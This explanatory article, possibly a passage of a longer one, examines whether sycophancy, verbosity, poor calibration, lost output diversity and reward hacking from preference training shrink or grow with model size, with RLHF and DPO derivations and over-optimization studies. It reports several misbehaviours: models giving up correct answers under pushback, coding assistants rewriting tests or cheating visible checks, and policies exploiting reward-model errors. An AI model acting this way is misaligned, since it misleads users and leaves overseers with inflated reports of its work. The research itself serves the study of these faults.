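# Do the side effects of preference training shrink or grow as language models get larger?

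## Preference training, its side effects, and three meanings of scale

In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, compare answers to the same request, and an algorithm adjusts a language model to write more answers of the kind they prefer. Chatbot developers have treated this as a standard step since 2023 because it makes a model much easier to use. As side effects, assistants trained this way tend to flatter their users, pad their answers, misjudge how sure they should be, give everyone much the same reply to an open question, and exploit weaknesses in whatever scores them. Models and preference datasets keep growing, so it matters whether these tendencies fade or get worse with scale.

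Published results disagree on whether the side effects of preference training shrink or grow as models get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) sorts reported trends by type of risk and lists some that worsen with size, some that improve, and many that are flat or mixed. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because "side effect" and "scale" each refer to several quantities that need not change together.

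### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, a network that predicts the next piece of text after training on a huge collection, mostly web pages. What it learns is stored in billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A base model continues text, so it answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

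The classic recipe for turning a base model into an assistant is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. Training on roughly 13,000 such prompts taught the base model, GPT-3, to imitate the format and manner of an assistant. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it does not yet involve comparing answers.

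Next came the preferences. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so that each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer, over some 33,000 prompts. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

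P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The procedure doesn't specify what makes an answer good, so if the contractors leaned towards longer answers, or ones that agreed with the person asking, then length and agreement will raise the score. The choices are also noisy, as the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model's score is therefore only a proxy reward. Researchers use the term gold reward for whatever measure stands in for what people really want.

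The last step is reinforcement learning, which gives the whole method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process would chase the score wherever it led, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each answer, training tries to raise

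reward score − β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model).

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving. If the starting model gives a certain answer one time in a hundred and the policy now gives it one time in ten, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much it can change to get a higher score.

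Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty, both relevant to the side effects. It keeps the policy producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy might settle on a single high-scoring reply.

The same paper introduced DPO, which dispenses with the separate reward model. For any reward and any β there is one best policy, and the formula for that policy can be inverted, so any policy implies a reward for which it would be the best. That implied reward is β times the logarithm above, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so cancels in a comparison of two answers. Rafailov and colleagues put the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward model's score and trained the policy directly on the pairs.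 DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF, with the same trade-off between reward and distance, but standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores new answers as the policy writes them.

Many current assistants also undergo training that doesn't rely on preferences, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, the policy receives a fixed reward if a program confirms that its answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and nothing otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that such a program returns the same score every time using almost no compute, and that a learned reward model has more flaws for a policy to exploit. Automatic checks still have flaws, however. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*,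 point out that a check on the final answer ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess with an invented justification receives the same reward as an honest derivation.

Developers still use preference training alongside RLVR because no program can check most answers to open-ended requests. Lambert describes the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as a mixture of checkable problems and preference-based reward models. A bad habit in such a model could come from either, so it is harder to tell whether preference training caused it.

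### Five side effects and how to measure them

Sycophancy is tailoring an answer to the user's stated or implied views or wishes at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In a common test, the user objects to a model's correct answers without giving evidence, and researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. For example, the model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user replies that it is surely Sydney, and the model apologizes and agrees.

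The term "sycophancy" covers a wide range of behaviors. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors along two dimensions. A model may defer to the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their abilities or feelings), and it may do so openly or through framing, tone and omission. Forty-four of the papers studied open agreement with checkable claims, and only one studied implicit deference to a user's abilities or character, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback.

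Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviors were. The researchers rated dropping a correct answer after pushback as the most sycophantic. They also rated unwarranted praise high and subtle deference to the person close to neutral. Individual researchers differed widely over where sycophancy begins, but 89% agreed that preference learning is its main cause. Their opinion is informed, but it still needs to be tested by comparing models from before and after preference training.

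A single model can show one of these behaviors without the others. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that agreement and praise can each occur without the other. Ye and colleagues also compare two benchmarks that rank Google's Gemini in opposite ways. Gemini is the most sycophantic of the models covered by SycEval, which counts how often models give in to factual rebuttals. It is the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. A finding that "sycophancy rises with size" therefore applies to one behavior on one test and may not hold for the others.

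Verbosity is length without added substance, such as three paragraphs on the boiling point of water. The simplest measure is the average number of words or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in answers to a fixed set of prompts, before and after training. Wang and colleagues attribute verbosity to raters who find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Some questions need a long answer, so a good study also measures whether the extra words improved the answer.

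Poor calibration is a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model has 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers and 70 are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. "Confidence" can mean the probability the model assigns internally to its answer or a figure it states in words. The two can differ, so results for one may not hold for the other.

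Loss of output diversity means that a model's answers to the same open question resemble one another more than they did before preference training. For example, sixty out of a hundred stories written for the same prompt might be about a lighthouse keeper. Researchers measure this by sampling many answers to one prompt and computing the average similarity between pairs, often with a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The similarity is a loss only where variety has value, which it doesn't for a question with one correct answer, such as 7 times 8.

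Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward or test without doing what the designer intended. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests. One measure of reward hacking is the share of tasks on which a model passes the check it can see but fails a hidden check of the same work. Wang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any case where optimization raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one, and they count verbosity and sycophancy as forms of it. Their usage is reasonable as an account of causes, but the narrower sense is more useful for studying trends with size, because flattery and test-tampering require quite different abilities and may well grow at different rates. The broader pattern is called over-optimization, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

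### What "larger" can mean

Scale most often means the number of parameters. The cleanest evidence comes from a size series, which is several sizes of one model family trained with the same or nearly the same recipe. InstructGPT is an early example, with models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Even within a size series, the policy and the reward model can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used only reward models of 6 billion parameters, so their largest policy was nearly thirty times the size of its reward model. The side effects could easily behave differently if the reward model grew along with the policy.

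Scale can also mean the amount of preference training, measured by either the number of comparisons or the amount of optimization against the reward model. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts, and Lambert puts the preference stage of the Tülu 3 recipe at about a million pairs. More comparisons can help the reward model predict what people want more accurately, while more optimization against the same reward model moves the policy further from its starting point and makes it more likely to exploit the reward model's flaws. These two changes may well have opposite effects on the same behavior.

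Scale can also refer to model generation, as when a company replaces an assistant with its successor. The base model, the preference data, the training method and usually the size all change at once, and the company may have tried to reduce the side effect directly. A drop in flattery from one release to the next may therefore have nothing to do with the extra parameters.

Inverse scaling means that a behavior gets worse as models get larger, normally measured in parameters. Sycophancy is a familiar candidate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces this idea to early tests in which larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. The term does not imply a particular cause. If base models, which have had no preference training, show the same trend, then preference training is not its source.

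### Level, added effect and correction cost

Because of that last possibility, a single number per model is not enough. The level of a side effect is how strong it is in the finished model. The added effect is how much of that strength comes from preference training, and measuring it requires running the same test on the starting model. A third quantity, which Canale calls the alignment burden, is the data, compute or lost capability it takes to bring the side effect below a set target. Canale suggests measuring it by the number of failures a fixed search finds, the effort needed to reach the target, or the capability lost in reaching it.

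Here is how the three can disagree. The figures are invented.

| | Smaller model | Model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers before preference training | 20% | 45% |
| Sycophantic answers after it (level) | 50% | 60% |
| Added effect | 30 points | 15 points |
| Corrective examples needed to get below 10% | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Preference training increases sycophancy half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one. The larger model is still more sycophantic afterward, because it was more sycophantic to begin with, so its users get more flattery. Tests of only the finished models therefore show that sycophancy grows with size, but measuring the effect of the training requires subtracting each model's sycophancy beforehand.

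A third answer comes from how much training is needed to correct the side effects, and it depends on the unit. A model ten times larger needs four times as many examples but about forty times as much compute, because each example takes roughly ten times as much compute on the larger model. Canale proposes comparing this increase in compute with the growth in the developer's budget. The fortyfold increase is more than the tenfold growth of a budget proportional to the number of parameters, but less than the hundredfold growth of a budget proportional to the square of that number. Training compute grows roughly with the square when developers increase the training text in proportion to the model.

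A starting model that already gives sycophantic answers 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from preference training, however harmful the preference data. If larger starting models are closer to that ceiling, the added effect will shrink with size for that reason alone. The added effect also has to be measured from the model that preference training began with, which has usually already had supervised fine-tuning. A study that compares the finished assistant with the raw base model counts the effects of both stages together. Companies seldom release the earlier versions of commercial assistants, so outsiders can usually measure only the final level of a side effect, not how much preference training added.

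## What theory predicts about size

The objective that RLHF and DPO share has an exact solution, which depends on how likely the starting model was to give each answer, how much the reward differs between answers, and the penalty strength β. The number of parameters doesn't appear in it. Model size can therefore matter only by changing one of those quantities or how close real training gets to the solution.

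### The exponential tilt

Take a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) for the policy's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training looks for the probabilities, adding up to 1, that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so extra probability must bring the same return on every answer. That return is the derivative, r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in its appendix, gives

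π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Researchers call this an exponential tilt. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

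Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. The reward is 0.5 higher for agreeing, and β is 0.25. The odds of agreeing then rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, whatever they were before training.

| Agreement before training | Agreement after training (level) | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 11 points |
| 20% | 65% | 45 points |
| 40% | 83% | 43 points |
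| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

If a small model starts at 40% sycophancy and a large one at 20%, the large one ends up less sycophantic even though training increased its sycophancy slightly more. The increase is largest for a model that starts at about 27% and is small for models that start near 0% or 100%. So with the same reward and penalty, the increase can grow, shrink or barely change with model size, depending on how sycophantic the models were before training.

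### When training increases agreement

Real answers vary in quality within each group, so there is no single reward for agreeing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. They show that at the exact solution the probability of agreeing with a user's false belief changes on a given prompt by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z.

Here p is the starting probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) In the example above with p at 40%, m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 3.6, which gives the 43 points in the table.

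The formula is a special case of a more general result. For any bounded measure of behavior, the change in its average equals its covariance with exp(reward/β) under the starting model, divided by Z. Training therefore increases length, praise or any other measured behavior that tends to accompany high values of exp(reward/β) in the starting model's answers.

With a strong penalty, exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This condition can fail when the penalty is weaker, because a few very high-scoring answers then dominate the averages of exp(reward/β). Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher mean reward (1 against 0.5), and training increases agreement at β = 5 but reduces it at β = 1. Similarly,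 a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make training increase agreement even when correcting answers have the higher mean.

The mean gap comes from the people who compared the answers. Shapira and colleagues show that if these people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The learned reward can therefore favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time against 90% of its rivals and 1% of the time against the rest, it wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative. When people's choices don't fit the formula, their bias toward agreement has to outweigh the error of the fit for the reward to favor agreement.

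These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Larger datasets and larger reward models come closer to meeting the first two assumptions, but the labelers' bias is fully present even when both are met.

Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. For each question, which included a misleading cue from the user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of samples, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. However, the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions,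 so part of the gap may arise because the reward models score an encouraging tone higher.

The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is β × log(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap. The resulting policy is closer to what ordinary RLHF would have produced than any other policy that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, which a policy under training might learn to evade, and the paper doesn't test it experimentally. It also removes only the sycophancy that training adds, so if larger starting models are more sycophantic, they would remain so.

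### Lost variety and misplaced confidence

The tilt doesn't reduce diversity by itself. It multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for all the equally rewarded answers to a prompt. Variety among good answers falls only if their rewards differ.

It usually does, because people like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers whose correctness raters had scored equally, and found that raters judged an answer more helpful overall when a base model considered it more probable. They model the reward as the answer's real merit plus α × log π₀(y), where α measures the liking for typical text. Putting this into the tilt gives

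π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(merit ÷ β).

When α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the exponent is 3. If three equally good stories start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 after rescaling to sum to 1. This concentration of probability on answers that were already likely, called sharpening, raises the chance that two readers get the same story from 38% to 64%.

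Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplies the probabilities. These estimates support a positive α, but they use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they can't be taken as the exponent for a real assistant.

How much variety this removes depends on how uneven the starting probabilities are. Three equally likely stories stay equally likely at any exponent, but if one starts clearly more likely, it takes up most of the probability as the exponent rises. A larger base model could lose less variety than a smaller one if it spreads its probability more evenly, or more if it concentrates its probability on one story.

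Better reward models would not remove the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimum favors the starting model's preferred answers even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. With the penalty weight β at 1, a model that starts at 50% apples ends at 70%, but one that starts at 70% ends at 84%. With β at 0.25, even the model that starts at 50% ends at 97%. When the penalty is very weak, small differences in reward become decisive. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that collapse follows from the objective itself, and restores variety by raising the reward of good answers that the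 starting model rarely gives. On this account, a more capable optimizer would only reach the collapsed solution more reliably.

Sharpening also distorts calibration. Suppose a well-calibrated starting model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. On questions like this, its first choice is right 60% of the time. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises its confidence in that choice to about 96%, but the choice is unchanged and still right 60% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by about 36 points. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that something like this happens in practice. They argue that preference training teaches a model to favor one answer in a pair more strongly than people do, and that the model then also favors one of the letters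 A to D too strongly, whether or not it is correct.

Raising probabilities to a power is the same operation as lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely outputs. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proves the equivalence for rewards that include the starting model's log-probability. Pure sharpening can therefore be reversed by raising the temperature, which restores the original probabilities. A reward for agreeing with the user, however, can move a wrong answer from second place to first, and no change of temperature can reverse that.

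A more accurate model has less room to become overconfident. A model that starts out right 95% of the time, with 95% confidence, can become overconfident by at most five percentage points. The same sharpening should therefore harm calibration less on questions that larger models answer more accurately.

### Arguments for shrinkage

A larger reward model should make fewer errors, such as mistaking a fluent falsehood for a fact, and so give the policy less to exploit. This is the usual case for optimism, but it covers only errors that come from the reward model's own limits. When a side effect comes from a preference that labelers really have, a more accurate reward model can make it worse. For example, if labelers choose agreement 73% of the time, the true reward gap is 1. If a weak reward model picks up only half of that gap, the 0.5 used in the worked example, a policy that starts out agreeing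 20% of the time ends at 65%. With an accurate reward model, the same policy would end at 93%.

Researchers could test the argument by training reward models of several sizes on the same comparisons and measuring the gap in score between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. The argument would gain support if this gap fell toward zero as the models grew. If it leveled off above zero, the labelers would be the likely source. Shapira and colleagues used three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and agreement scored higher on a similar share of prompts in each. This is mild evidence against the optimistic view, but the models also differ in architecture and training data, and all are small by current standards.

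The policy's knowledge gives a better argument. If a model is sure of the truth whatever the user believes, p is close to zero, so p(1 − p) is too, and the tilt changes p only slightly. In the first row of the table, a model that agrees only 2% of the time gains just 11 points. But a low β can remove this protection. If β falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the same reward gap multiplies the odds of agreement by 22,000, which takes even that model above 99%. A size series trained against one reward model with the same β would support the argument if both starting agreement and the added effect fell as the policy grew. The fall should be much larger on questions of fact that the larger models know than on matters of opinion, where knowing more doesn't settle the answer.

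### Arguments for growth

Larger policies may also find more ways to exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a worthless answer five points above everything else, and β is 0.25. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving that answer by about 500 million. If the starting model would give it one time in a trillion, the optimal policy still rarely does. If a more capable starting model would give it one time in a million, the optimal policy gives it almost every time. Real training can reinforce the answer only after sampling it, which also makes the more capable model more likely to learn it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty fails to protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the errors get larger.

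People sometimes cite a theorem by Skalse and colleagues (2022) to support this argument. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the result, a finite set of policies always allows some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but a sufficiently rich set allows none, apart from trivial ones. The theorem distinguishes finite sets from continuous ones, not small models from large ones, and even a small neural network has continuously adjustable parameters. It therefore gives a reason to expect exploitable flaws at every size, but it doesn't address how fast training finds them.

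The clearest evidence that side effects grow with model size would be a wider gap between proxy and gold reward in larger policies, when policies of several sizes are trained against one fixed reward model and stopped at the same KL divergence. The experiment should also hold the number of preference comparisons fixed, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves that this number limits how far optimization can usefully go.

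Evidence from coding tasks is currently mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold in one environment, where visible cheating appeared only in models that could also predict what the evaluator would accept. *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger models have smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although no model closes the gap. The two results are compatible, because a model may need some skill to spot an exploit and more skill to solve the task without it. Neither paper isolates the effect of preference training, and the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons.

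Sycophancy could also grow with size because a model must detect a user's opinion before it can tailor an answer to it. Someone who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change has implied a view without stating it. A small model may miss the implication and answer neutrally, while a larger one can infer the view and agree with it. Larger reward models may likewise become better at recognizing, and so rewarding, this subtle kind of agreement. If this is right, sycophancy should grow with size mainly where users hint at their views, and much less where they state them outright.

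These effects can easily offset each other. The small model in the earlier example goes from 40% agreement to 83% with a reward gap of 0.5. A larger model's knowledge might halve its starting agreement to 20%, while its better grasp of what users want to hear widens the reward gap. If the gap widens to 0.7, the larger model ends at 80%, slightly less sycophantic than the small one. If it widens to 0.8, the larger model ends at 86%. Once the rewards are known, theory predicts the direction in which training shifts a model's answers, but whether the result grows or shrinks with size depends on how large each effect is, which only experiments can determine.

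## Over-optimization measured against a stand-in for human judgment

To track over-optimization, researchers need both the gold and proxy rewards at every stage of training. Using human judges for the gold reward is very expensive, because each stage needs new judgments and the differences between stages are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a model.

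"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold reward model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as better. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Scoring takes so little compute that they could plot both rewards over the whole course of optimization.

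If the InstructGPT contractors preferred flattering answers, the gold model would reward flattery too. A policy that became more flattering could then score higher on both the proxy and gold rewards, and the experiment would record this as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this kind of gap, between the labels and what people really want, as the main limitation of their work. Their curves measure how far a policy exploits the proxy's errors in copying the gold model, not whether people's own biases do more harm in larger models.

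### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy unchanged. The second was reinforcement learning, mostly with the KL penalty set to zero.

Optimizing against a proxy can lead to a worse answer, as it did for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one scored highest by a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 1,000 answers, the highest-scoring was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

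To describe the curves, the paper measures the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000. The fitted formulas for the gold reward R are

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d).

R is measured in standard deviations of gold scores and is zero for the starting policy. The coefficient a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly further movement reduces the gain. (The paper writes α and β, but β already stands for the penalty strength here.) Each method and each proxy has its own a and b. The second formula fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

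Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling. Gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = a/(2b) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. By a KL divergence of 16, the gain in gold reward is gone, although the proxy score has kept rising.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different faults in the proxy. Random error in its scores makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward, which lowers a. The eventual fall in gold reward, governed by b, probably comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher far past the point where length helps.

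The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. KL divergence allows fair comparisons only within one method, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so the penalty helped no more than stopping early. The authors caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

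### Larger reward models

With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxies led to higher gold reward. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b fell smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Gold reward peaks where log d = a/b − 1, so even a small fall in b moves the peak a long way. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.4 to 1.8. This is good evidence that larger reward models leave a policy less to exploit, at least when the gold standard is another model of the same kind.

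More comparisons helped too, but below about 2,000 of them, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons to get past this threshold. The authors say in a footnote that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much fresh data helps. Suppose developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times, covering a distance of d/k each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by b × d × log k. Larger reward models have a smaller b, so they should gain less from fresh data at a given distance. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports higher gold scores with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million,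 though both are very small.

However, a larger reward model isn't always safer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits a known weakness. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion, on most types of exploit. These models come from different families, so their training data may matter more than their size.

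Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. The larger one produced better policies on mathematics and coding, but the smaller one had a clear advantage on AlignBench, a test of general answer quality. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted the noise in the preference data. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect, but their gold labels had no noise, so it could still happen with human preferences.

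### Larger policies

In theory, a more capable policy might find more errors in a fixed reward model. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both policies, although the authors had expected the larger one to over-optimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had reached a lower KL divergence than the smaller one.

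The added exploitation didn't grow with policy size, although the larger policy benefited less. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from two policy sizes only a factor of five apart. Gao and colleagues also say that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the fitted laws may break down once policies can.

### Direct methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it over-optimizes too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain why with a small example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. DPO's training loss is lowest whenever the policy treats these two answers equally. The policy can give each of them half the probability, or it can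 give both almost none and put nearly all of it on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training leaves much of the policy undetermined in the same way.

The team used about 92,000 comparisons to train models to summarize Reddit posts. The models came from Pythia, an open family, and had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Training used DPO or one of two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each method and size, the team tried seven strengths of the penalty that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Instead of a gold reward, they used the win rate, the share of posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

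Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the curves well. When the KL penalty was weak, many runs reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

The smallest model over-optimized most. At the same penalty strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the two larger models did, and its win rates were lower and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this decline, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

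Weaker models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in DPO's implied reward on new prompts could be predicted from answer length alone. Length predicted far more of it in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. At every size, length also predicted more when the penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. The researchers hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or one held close to its starting point, learns the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones.

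This measure shows how closely the implied reward follows length, not how long the answers are, so a larger model could still pad its answers. Length also wasn't the only problem, since the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimized when the team added a correction for length to its training.

### Agents with a misspecified reward

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained small neural networks, not language models, in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards that were wrong in known ways, so they could compute the true reward exactly. They varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

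In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to brake and the average speed rose. But the stopped car never arrived, so the average commute got longer.

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell abruptly at some network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy, and the trend among smaller networks was little help in predicting the drop. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a proxy that looks sound on ordinary behavior can still fail under a stronger optimizer. More capable agents didn't always do worse, though. In Riverraid, with a reward for surviving while shooting as little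 as possible, agents with larger networks flew better and usually also earned a higher game score, which was the true reward.

### Why the results disagree

Canale sorts these findings into three trends: worse with size for Pan and colleagues, better with size for Rafailov and colleagues, and nearly flat for the policies of Gao and colleagues. Much of the conflict goes away when the findings are separated by which part of the system grew.

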